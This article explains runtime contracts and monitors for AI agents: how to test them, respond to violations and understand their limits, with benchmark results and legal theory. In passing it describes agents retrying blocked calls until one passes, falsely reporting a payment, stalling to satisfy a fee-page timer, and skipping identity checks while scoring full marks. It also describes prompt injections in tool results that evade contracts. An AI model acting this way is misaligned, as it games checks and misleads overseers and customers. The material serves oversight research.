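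A contract can contain several of these sets. If rule D forbids messages to the ward after 10 p.m., it conflicts with A alone. A hospital that discovers only the first conflict might let the assistant call a night pharmacist, but the assistant still couldn't comply with both A and D. ContrAgent therefore lists every minimal set. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024) addresses this problem. ContrAgent doesn't report sets whose assumptions can't all be true at once, because those contracts never apply in the same session.

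As with the hospital rules on emergency treatment, a solver can miss these conflicts, because daytime sessions satisfy all four rules. Developers should ask the solver for a session in which a prescription changes at 11 p.m. They can test each rule's trigger in this way, and then each pair of triggers. Forty rules have 780 pairs, few enough for a program to check.

### Does it accept good sessions and reject bad ones?

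A rule can pass all these tests and still differ from the organisation's policy. To detect this, developers need sessions that someone has already judged. In *AgentOrca*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe how they generated such cases for an early version of the SOPBench benchmark. They take an action with several conditions and vary which ones hold. To book a driving test, for example, a user must be old enough, be eligible and choose a valid time. A language model writes cases for different combinations, and a program that encodes the conditions determines the correct result.

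Tests should include cases that break only one condition. If a bad session breaks three rules, a contract that lacks two of them will still reject it, so the test won't reveal that they are missing.

The programs that check the rules can also make wrong judgements. For *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), researchers wrote a second program for every rule, working only from a fixed policy text. On recordings from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, this exposed an error in the first program. It had matched tool calls to results by an identifier that most recordings reuse, so it attached unrelated results to some completed actions. The researchers also dropped two policies because their wording was ambiguous.

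*Soteria* (2026), which describes another system for enforcing policies on agents, reports correcting wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing its results. Such tests are meant to find these mistakes, but once developers have corrected a contract against one set of sessions, they need a new set to measure how well it works.

### What would it have blocked last month?

Next, developers can replay last month's sessions through the monitor with blocking off and read the ones it would have interrupted. Each interruption points to a real violation, a mistake in the contract or an unwritten exception. Li and colleagues, who built VIGIL, checked 216 runs of published agent "skills" (packages of instructions and tools) from companies such as NVIDIA. They confirmed violations in 34 runs and found a defect in NVIDIA's specifications, which the maintainer acknowledged.

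The replay also gives an estimate of overblocking, which researchers measure in different ways:

| Measure | Used by | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags | *AgentPolicyForge* | Ignores whether the agent could still have finished |
| Share of permitted tasks that the agent completes | SOPBench | Includes failures that have nothing to do with the contract |
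| Share of cases where the agent refuses or escalates although it had the evidence and authority to act | Song | Somebody has to judge whether it had them |

The first measure, which *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) calls "over-block", varies widely between systems. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. When Xiao and colleagues replayed SOPBench recordings from 23 models, ContrAgent flagged under 1% of the safe sessions for 19 models and at most 4.5% for any model. Even at 1%, a bank with 10,000 harmless sessions a month would interrupt 100 of them.

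Like the replay of the MedAgentBench runs, this one can't show what the agent would have done after a block. Song notes that recorded tool results become invalid once the agent departs from the recorded path. In their replay of AgentDojo, Xiao and colleagues counted every blocked task as failed, which understates completion because some agents would have recovered. To measure completion properly, developers need live runs, first on test systems and then on a small share of real sessions.

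### Responding to a violation

Once the monitor can intervene, developers have to choose what happens when a proposed action breaks a rule. Each choice has its own way of failing:

| Response | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The payment service never receives the request | The agent gives up, or tells the customer that it paid |
| Explain and allow a retry | "Refund rejected: check the policy first" | The agent ignores the message, or varies the request until one version passes |
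| Substitute | The monitor saves a letter as a draft instead of sending it | The agent and the customer both believe the letter went out |
| Refer to a person | A manager receives the payment request | The manager is away, or approves everything |
| Stop the session | The monitor disconnects the agent's tools | The customer has a cancelled flight and no replacement |

By default, ContrAgent blocks a call that violates a contract, but the contract can instead redirect the call or refer it to a person. In each case, the agent receives a message that names the contract and, where possible, the next step. The message works well if the agent only missed a step, such as an identity check. It's less useful for an absolute prohibition, because no retry can succeed and the explanation may help a manipulated agent find a gap. Developers can limit retries and then refer the case to a person.

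The monitor must also leave rejected calls out of the trace. Suppose a manager approves one payment, but the agent first enters the wrong payee and a rule about payees blocks the request. If the monitor still recorded the request as a payment, it would count the approval as used and block the corrected payment too. ContrAgent avoids this by removing rejected calls from the trace.

When an agent refers an action to a person, Song recommends testing that it stops before the action has any effect, and that it then follows the contract whether the person approves or refuses. The monitor should check the action again when the person answers, because an account balance or allergy list may have changed in the meantime.

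Blocking an agent's actions doesn't always reduce task completion. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases where it helped, because the blocked action would have silently changed a database and left the agent unable to finish the task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the gates it tested. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) proposes a milder approach that makes skipped checks visible without blocking anything. This is too weak for payments or prescriptions but could suit rules about routine paperwork.

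### Open duties and permanent effects

ContrAgent's reminder about unmet duties works only if the agent is still running, so it fails if a customer closes the app or a server crashes. The monitor should pass unmet duties to ordinary software, each with a deadline and a person responsible for it. That software can send a standard message to confirm a changed flight, but it should alert a nurse if the duty is to explain a new dose to a patient.

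Developers also have to define when a session ends. If a chat stays open until the customer replies, a duty can go unmet forever without counting as a violation.

Some violations are discovered only after the agent has acted. Li and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software can then undo earlier steps. It can restore a file from a saved copy, but it can't recall an email that someone has read or a dose that a nurse has given. Even a refund may leave the customer with an overdraft fee. For actions that can't be fully undone, the safest design separates preparation from execution. For example, the agent prepares a payment, and the bank holds it for ten minutes before sending it.

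If the payment service doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and it might pay twice if it tries again. Song's rules for passing work between agents include a unique key for each request, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again. A payment service can use the same method.

### ContrAgent on SOPBench

The most detailed live test of such a contract uses SOPBench. Xiao and colleagues took 40 tasks from each of seven domains: banking, vehicle licensing, healthcare, hotels, libraries, universities and online shopping. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks in which it did not carry out the forbidden action. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. Each cell gives success and then safety, in per cent, averaged over three trials:

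| Condition | Bank | Healthcare | Mean of seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 70 / 65 | 90 / 48 | 91 / 32 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 58 / 100 | 52 / 95 | 64 / 94 |
| Second model judges each call | 42 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 24 / 98 |
| Contracts | 70 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 90 / 98 |

The second model made the agent about as safe as the contracts did, but with it the agent completed only a quarter of its permitted tasks. In the bank, the contracts prevented every forbidden action without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. The agent failed 30% of the permitted tasks there even without a procedure, so the contracts didn't cause those failures.

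In healthcare, the success rate fell from 90% to 83%, or by at most three tasks, because the agent didn't always retry after a block. The contracts add nothing to the prompt, so the agent learns about a rule only when it breaks it. Giving the agent the procedure as well might help it recover, but might also make it refuse more. None of the four conditions combines the contracts with the procedure.

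Longer procedures widened the gap between prompting and contracts. This table groups the tasks by their number of constraints and again gives success and then safety:

| Condition | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 93 / 79 | 82 / 44 | 84 / 29 | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 87 / 100 | 62 / 98 | 73 / 83 | 48 / 90 | 18 / 84 |
| Second model judges each call | 68 / 100 | 26 / 98 | 12 / 100 | 12 / 100 | 6 / 96 |
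| Contracts | 78 / 100 | 77 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 83 / 92 | 100 / 100 |

With one or two constraints, the prompt was as safe as the contracts and let the agent complete more tasks. With ten or more, the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks under the prompt and all of them under the contracts. A developer with a two-line procedure may gain little from a contract in ordinary use, though a prompt can't guarantee compliance.

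Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the benchmark's own procedures, so safety scores close to 100% are unsurprising. The score was lower in the university domain, at 83%, where the benchmark couldn't distinguish a permitted change from the forbidden one. The success figures are more informative, because the design doesn't ensure that an agent will recover from a block. Because the researchers have a link to Sponsio Labs, an independent team should repeat the test with current models. That team should also check the tasks, because *Compile, Then Page*, from July 2026, left out some permitted tasks that none of the benchmark's earlier test runs had passed.

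### Why outcome scores are not enough

Many benchmarks, including τ²-bench, score only the result. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), τ²-bench checks the final database and certain statements about the conversation. An agent that skips an identity check still gets full marks if it happens to be talking to the right customer.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to check sessions against them. In 58 sessions where Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks on τ²-bench, it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%).

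Most of these violations were probably minor. Across all 140 Claude sessions, 449 of the 723 violations consisted of sending text to the customer and making a tool call in the same message. AgentPex also flagged one agent for not re-reading the bookings it had cancelled, a step from a plan that AgentPex itself had generated. But it also found serious violations, including seven cases in which the model o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. Sharma and colleagues checked 13 of the flags by hand and confirmed them all, though a tool whose flags were wrong 20% of the time would pass that check about one time in 18.

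ContrAgent's joint score combines both kinds of test. A task counts only if the agent gets the right result in all four attempts and breaks none of 37 coded rules in any of them. The table gives the share of tasks with four correct results, followed by the joint score:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 60% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 25% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% → 47% | 40% → 28% | 19% → 12% |
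| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% → 13% | 26% → 14% | 18% → 3% |
| o4-mini | 46% → 41% | 38% → 30% | 26% → 12% |

Claude's zero scores come mostly from the same rule about text and tool calls. The other models lost points for different reasons. In telecom, for example, o4-mini often acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested somewhat newer ones on τ-bench and found violations in 27% to 78% of successful sessions. GPT-5 did best, but the share of retail tasks it got right in all four attempts falls from 58% to 24% if violations disqualify an attempt. Mistral Large 3 had more successes in retail than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but Kimi had more without a violation. The study also counts false statements and unanswered questions as violations, so its figures aren't directly comparable with ContrAgent's.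 GPT-5 was both one of the models tested and the judge. The researchers read all 131 flagged successes in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% of them, but this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (October 2026) reports much lower figures. Without enforcement, only 10 of 189 successful airline sessions on τ²-bench broke a coded rule. In another set of runs, with the model gemma-4-26B, 17 of 98 did. The paper explains that a forbidden change to the database often also makes the final state wrong, so the agent fails the task anyway. An outcome score therefore catches many forbidden changes but misses skipped checks and false statements, which do not change the database. Developers should report results for each rule, because a single percentage can mostly reflect message format.

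### Keeping the contract up to date

Song recommends that every contract have an accountable owner from the business side and a version number, and that every rule have a permanent identifier. If the organisation retires rule 7, nobody reuses the number, so old logs and tests still refer to the right rule. Each rule should also point to the exact text it came from. A record could look like this:

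```
rule: R07
text: No payment above £10,000 without a manager's approval
source: Payments policy, section 4.2, as of 3 March 2026
owner: Head of payments
contract version: 2.1.0
in force from: 1 April 2026
tests: approve-pay (accept), approve-pay-pay (reject)
```

The dates determine which version of the contract applies to an old session. If the limit falls to £5,000 on 1 October, an unapproved payment of £7,000 on 30 September still complies. A monitor that checks September's logs against October's rules would wrongly report a violation. The organisation also has to decide which version applies to a session open at midnight.

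Song keeps tool names out of the contract and puts them in separate files that refer to its rules. Engineers can then rename a tool without a new contract version, but they still have to test the connection. Other changes require different tests:

| What changed | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Law or company policy | The monitor enforces an old limit, or a new rule conflicts with an existing one | The translation of the changed text, the conflict search and the review of test sessions |
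| A tool | A renamed field leaves a rule with nothing to check, or a new tool has no rules | The check that every rule applies, on new sessions |
| The agent's model | The agent recovers from fewer blocks, or its wording confuses a labeller | Live runs on permitted and forbidden tasks, and the labellers' error rates |

When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the agent completed far fewer permitted tasks under the same contracts, even though a monitor enforces rules about tool calls whichever model proposes them. Song treats a supplier's forced change of model as a new release, even if the organisation has changed no code. A "release manifest" records the exact contract, prompts, model and tool definitions that go live together, so the organisation can return to the previous combination if the new one fails.

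Every real incident should become a permanent test. Song allows developers to change or retire a test when the rules change, but only after a review and never just to make a failing release pass. In the payment example, the new limit turns the £7,000 session from a known good case into a known bad one. The head of payments should approve the change to the test along with the new limit.

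## Why a precise contract can still miss what was meant

A monitor's verdict depends only on which predicates are true and in what order. This provably limits every contract, whatever language it is written in.

A session's history is everything that happens in it, whether or not the software records it. Let λ(h) be the ordered list of predicates that are true at each step of a history h. A contract's verdict is a function V of that list. Suppose h₁ is acceptable and h₂ is not, but λ(h₁) = λ(h₂). Then V(λ(h₁)) = V(λ(h₂)), so the contract either wrongly accepts h₂ or wrongly rejects h₁.

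Choosing the verdict at random doesn't help. If the monitor rejects such histories with probability q, it wrongly rejects h₁ with probability q and wrongly accepts h₂ with probability 1 − q. The two error rates add up to 1, so the developers can only reduce one by increasing the other.

For example, a clinic's assistant might obtain consent for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The contract requires it to name the procedure, describe the alternatives, state the risk of perforation, invite questions and get a clear yes. Two patients have identical conversations with it, ending with "No questions, thanks, I'm happy to go ahead." One patient knows that a perforation is a hole in the bowel that may need surgery, but the other thinks it is a kind of cramp, so she hasn't understood what she agreed to. A perfect labeller would still give both conversations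 the same labels.

In the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other tool results. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs against their contracts and examined the attacks that got through. In 82% of these attacks, the agent made no malicious tool call, so the contracts had nothing to block. In the other 18%, the attacker steered the agent into a call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

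### Five ways a contract can fail

A contract may lack a requirement. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant phones patients to remind them of appointments, and its contract covers the calling hours, the phone number and the date. One evening it leaves a message from "the sexual health clinic" on an answering machine that a whole family uses. The monitor reports no violation because no rule covers what a message may reveal, and the clinic learns of the problem from a complaint. The clinic could fix this by adding a rule that messages may name the hospital but not the department.

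An open-textured term is harder to repair. Suppose an insurer covers thefts that customers report "promptly", and its developers encode this as "within 48 hours". The assistant rejects a claim from a woman who reported a burglary after 50 hours because she was in hospital, but accepts one from a man who waited 47 hours for no reason. The typical signs of this problem are that staff overrule many decisions close to the limit and disagree with each other about them. Raising the limit to 72 hours only causes the same disputes over claims near the new limit. A better rule can settle the clear cases, such as reports within a day, and leave the rest to a person.

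People agree on how to handle an unforeseen exception as soon as they see it. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant may not issue a repeat prescription more than seven days early, and a flood destroys the medicines of 300 patients in one town. The monitor blocks all their requests as too early, and staff start working around it. The pharmacy can add a rule for emergencies, but only after somebody has thought of floods, and the next exception will probably be something else.

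A proxy can also be satisfied without achieving its purpose, as when the lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the false claims. For example, an investment platform that wants customers to understand its fees might require the fee page to stay open for 60 seconds before a purchase. The assistant opens the page, asks the customer to wait while it prepares the order, and completes the purchase after 61 seconds. Many logged times are just above the minimum, but complaints about unexpected fees don't fall. The platform could instead ask customers what they will pay in the first year, which would be a better test unless the assistant gave them the figure just before the question.

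Finally, the contract may rest on a false assumption about the system's environment. Suppose a law firm's AI assistant has to tell a client about a settlement offer before it expires, and the contract treats the mail server's "delivered" status as proof that the client was told. The client's contact left her company in March, but her old mailbox still accepts messages. The trace shows that the assistant met its duty on time, and the firm discovers that the client never got the message when the client asks why the offer lapsed. Requiring a reply from a named person would fix this case.

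The proof helps show which repairs can work. The reminder call needs only a new rule, because the department's name is already in the message. The fee page and the mailbox need new evidence, because the existing predicates have the same values whether or not the customer read the page or the client read the email. The proof doesn't apply to the insurer's disputed claims, because it requires one history to be acceptable and the other not, and people disagree about which one is acceptable.

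### Why drafters can't settle everything in advance

Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart calls the clear cases the core and the debatable ones the penumbra. Somebody has to decide whether a toy car is a vehicle, because we can only use logic to work out what follows from that decision.

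More careful drafting doesn't remove the problem, for two reasons Hart gives in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Drafters don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't imagine. Someone who bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet matters more than letting cars in, but not whether it matters more than letting a child drive an electric toy car. Rules of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty, but they also contain general words that need interpreting.

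Drafters of a formal contract have to make the choice early. If they define "promptly" as within 48 hours, the woman in hospital counts as late. Hart describes this as settling issues "in the dark". But he also thinks people need some rules they can apply without consulting an official. Fixed rules work well when one feature almost always outweighs the others, as with killing, or when any clear answer will do, as with which side of the road to drive on. By the same reasoning, a contract can safely ban an assistant from deleting patients' records or require a particular date format.

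Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that a rule's words alone can't settle even the core cases. Schauer (2008) revisits their debate in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller's example was a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as any car, and a labeller would have no doubt about marking it as one, but the ban was probably not meant for memorials. The flood case is similar, since the prescriptions are clearly early.

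*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work that rules and standards require. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is decided before people act, while the content of a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", is decided when somebody judges the conduct afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is more worthwhile when the same question comes up often. Suppose an insurer's staff need 60 hours to agree on a rule for late reports, and an expert needs six minutes to judge a claim without one. The rule saves time after 600 claims, which takes three days for an insurer with 200 late reports a day but 60 years for one with ten a year.

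Kaplow separates the level of detail from the choice between a rule and a standard. The insurer's rule could include exceptions for hospital stays, travel and bereavement, and might then produce fairer decisions than a tired claims handler who has only the word "promptly". Rules seem cruder than standards partly because people compare a simple rule with a standard applied by someone who considers everything.

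### Gaps that courts and customs fill

Human contracts also have gaps, but people manage to work with them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) examines why, and what this means for reward functions, the scores that developers use to train AI systems. Parties to a contract can't foresee every event, some events are too expensive to describe, and a court couldn't verify others. Developers who write a reward function face similar problems.

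Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, nothing in the reward stops the robot from knocking it over. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention it. They argue that institutions outside the contract, such as culture and law, supply the missing terms. The worker knows what people normally expect, and a court can read an implied term into the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research into AI systems that can connect an incomplete instruction with these outside norms.

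A monitor instead applies a fixed default to any action that no clause covers, regardless of what a sensible employer would want. The agent itself may do better, because a behavioural contract only restricts an agent that has already learned a great deal about human expectations, whereas a reward function defines what the robot learns to pursue. Most current language models would probably avoid the vase even if no clause mentioned vases.

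This advantage could shrink if developers trained the agent to satisfy the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on research about pay, which shows that rewarding the measurable parts of a job can reduce effort on the rest. If a consent assistant were rewarded for covering the required items, it would have little incentive to slow down for a confused patient. Xiao and colleagues include turning contracts into rewards for further training in their list of future work, so developers may soon face this problem.

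### Could more predicates solve it?

An engineer could respond to the proof that when the contract can't tell two histories apart, the developers can collect the missing evidence. Xiao and colleagues show how much this can help. They built four forbidden sequences in which each call was legitimate by itself, such as three transfers under a policy that allows two. A checker that sees one call at a time can't detect any of them. ContrAgent, which also uses the history, caught all four without rejecting the permitted sequences.

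The clinic could similarly have its assistant ask each patient to explain the main risk in her own words. The patient who thinks a perforation is a cramp would probably give a wrong answer, so the two conversations would differ. But another patient might repeat "a hole in the bowel" without realising that it could require an operation. Asking more questions would catch more misunderstandings, but the software can record only the patient's answers, not the understanding the clinic cares about.

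Contracts can still catch many problems that seem to require judgement. On R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of agent behaviour, ContrAgent caught 87% of the 301 unsafe records, and 97% of its flags were correct. It got 91.8% on a score combining these two measures, compared with about 89% for people. Xiao and colleagues wrote the contracts from the benchmark's own list of risks, which probably helped. They describe the records it missed as "semantic rather than procedural", meaning that checking tool calls couldn't show they were unsafe.

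### Could the contract refer doubtful cases?

A contract can also leave a case undecided and refer it to a person. This answers the proof better, because a person isn't limited to the existing predicates. A nurse can phone both colonoscopy patients and find out that one has misunderstood.

The difficulty is the amount of work. If a service with 10,000 sessions a day refers 5% of them, reviewers receive 500 cases. At six minutes each, these take 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours a day. Nine people would have to review cases for more than five and a half hours each. The table shows the daily hours under other assumptions:

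| Share of sessions referred | One minute each | Six minutes each | Fifteen minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 10 | 25 |
| 5% | 8.3 | 50 | 125 |
| 10% | 16.7 | 100 | 250 |

One-minute reviews would need only one or two people, but a reviewer can't phone a patient and check her understanding in a minute. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that a reviewer given a long block of text under time pressure may approve actions without properly checking them. It adds that someone can manipulate an agent into reaching the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. It still describes human judgement as valuable when the system requests it selectively and gives the reviewer the relevant context.

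Selecting the doubtful cases is also hard, because the contract has to detect the doubt. Both consent conversations look clear, and so does Fuller's truck. The clinic should therefore refer cases based on how much harm a mistake could do, as well as how uncertain the labeller is. For example, it could have a nurse speak to every patient who agrees to an invasive procedure. With 500 such patients a day, this would still take 50 hours of nurses' time, but it would include the patients whose misunderstanding leaves no sign in the trace.

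Past decisions can reduce the work. Hart notes that courts gradually specify what "reasonable care" requires as their decisions become precedents. If 200 of the 500 daily referrals raise the same question, the organisation can answer it once, write a new rule and save 20 hours a day. It should keep sampling those cases, because the new rule will have exceptions too.

### Could experts judge against written criteria?

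Some duties may work better as standards than as rules. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care rather than listing every precaution, and a court later weighs the danger against the burden of avoiding it. A clinic could similarly require its assistant to explain risks "in a way the patient can follow" and have clinicians grade conversations against written criteria. These might include whether the assistant used everyday words, responded to signs of confusion and checked the patient's understanding.

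Having clinicians grade transcripts against criteria can catch failures that no coded rule describes, and the criteria make their grades easier to compare. But clinicians also have to interpret phrases such as "signs of confusion", so the criteria reduce disagreement without ending it. The two colonoscopy patients' transcripts are identical, so graders can't distinguish the patients either without speaking to them.

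Grading also happens after the conversation, which may be soon enough if the colonoscopy is three weeks away but is too late for a payment that has already left the account. Expert grading is therefore most useful for finding patterns. Grading 50 conversations a day at six minutes each takes five hours, and it might show the clinic that the assistant regularly uses the word "perforation" without explaining it.

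### Is a partial contract better than a prompt?

Defenders of contracts can accept all these limits and still argue that the realistic alternative is a prompt, which guarantees nothing. The SOPBench results support this argument for long, explicit procedures.

The AgentDojo results point the same way, with some caveats. Without a defence, the main attack succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time. Repeating the user's request in the prompt reduced this to 27.8%, and contracts reduced it to 11.1%. With the repeated request, the agent completed 85.5% of tasks that contained no attack, compared with 71.8% under the contracts. But Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts on recorded runs of the undefended agent, which completed 72.6% of these tasks, so the contracts couldn't have scored higher than that. The contracts also benefited from taking each task's legitimate recipients partly from the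 benchmark's reference solution, which a company wouldn't have for a real request.

A prompt can also cover things that a contract can't. "Make sure the patient understands" is too vague to be a good predicate, but a capable model may respond to it by rephrasing a sentence that seems to puzzle the patient. Developers can use a contract for actions that must never happen and a prompt for everything that requires judgement. The partial contract is then an improvement, as long as nobody treats it as complete and removes the other safeguards.

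### Do formal rules create false assurance?

Critics worry that people will take a report of "contract kept" to mean that the assistant behaved well. Mathematical language makes this misreading more tempting, and the claims made for AWS Greenlight and the Lean-Agent Protocol already encourage it. The risk also exists where developers are more careful, since some of AutoCedar's verified policies were wrong.

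Defenders reply that writing rules formally exposes disagreements that vague wording hides. Van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish interpretation, which determines what a norm requires, from qualification, which determines how the facts of a case fit the norm's terms. Both are subjective, and people may dispute them in court. Once someone has formalised both, software can assess the case unambiguously. If an insurer rejects a claim as late, the customer can then see that the insurer interpreted "promptly" as 48 hours and challenge that interpretation. She might not know what to challenge if a claims handler had simply decided that she was late.

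There is good evidence for this benefit. Formal translation exposed problems in the jaundice guideline that peer review had missed. It also exposed ambiguous sentences in Australian copyright law.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that no system can be designed to prevent every violation of formal rules, because people interpret norms differently, norms conflict, and some duties require actions that software can't force users to take. A system therefore also needs ways to detect violations and respond to them, for example with penalties or compensation.

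Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different people. Drafters see the disagreements while they write the rules, but a manager who later sees only a green tick doesn't know that the drafters argued for a week about what "promptly" meant. The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Exaggerated claims and wrong policies show that people could be misled, but they don't show that people check an assistant less carefully when it has a contract.

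An organisation could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same 100 sessions, ten of which contain a serious fault that no clause covers, and showing only one group the monitor's verdict of "contract kept". If that group finds fewer of the faults, the verdict is giving false assurance. The organisation could then try a more specific message, such as "No violation of these 12 rules. No rule checks whether the patient understood", and see whether the reviewers find more faults.
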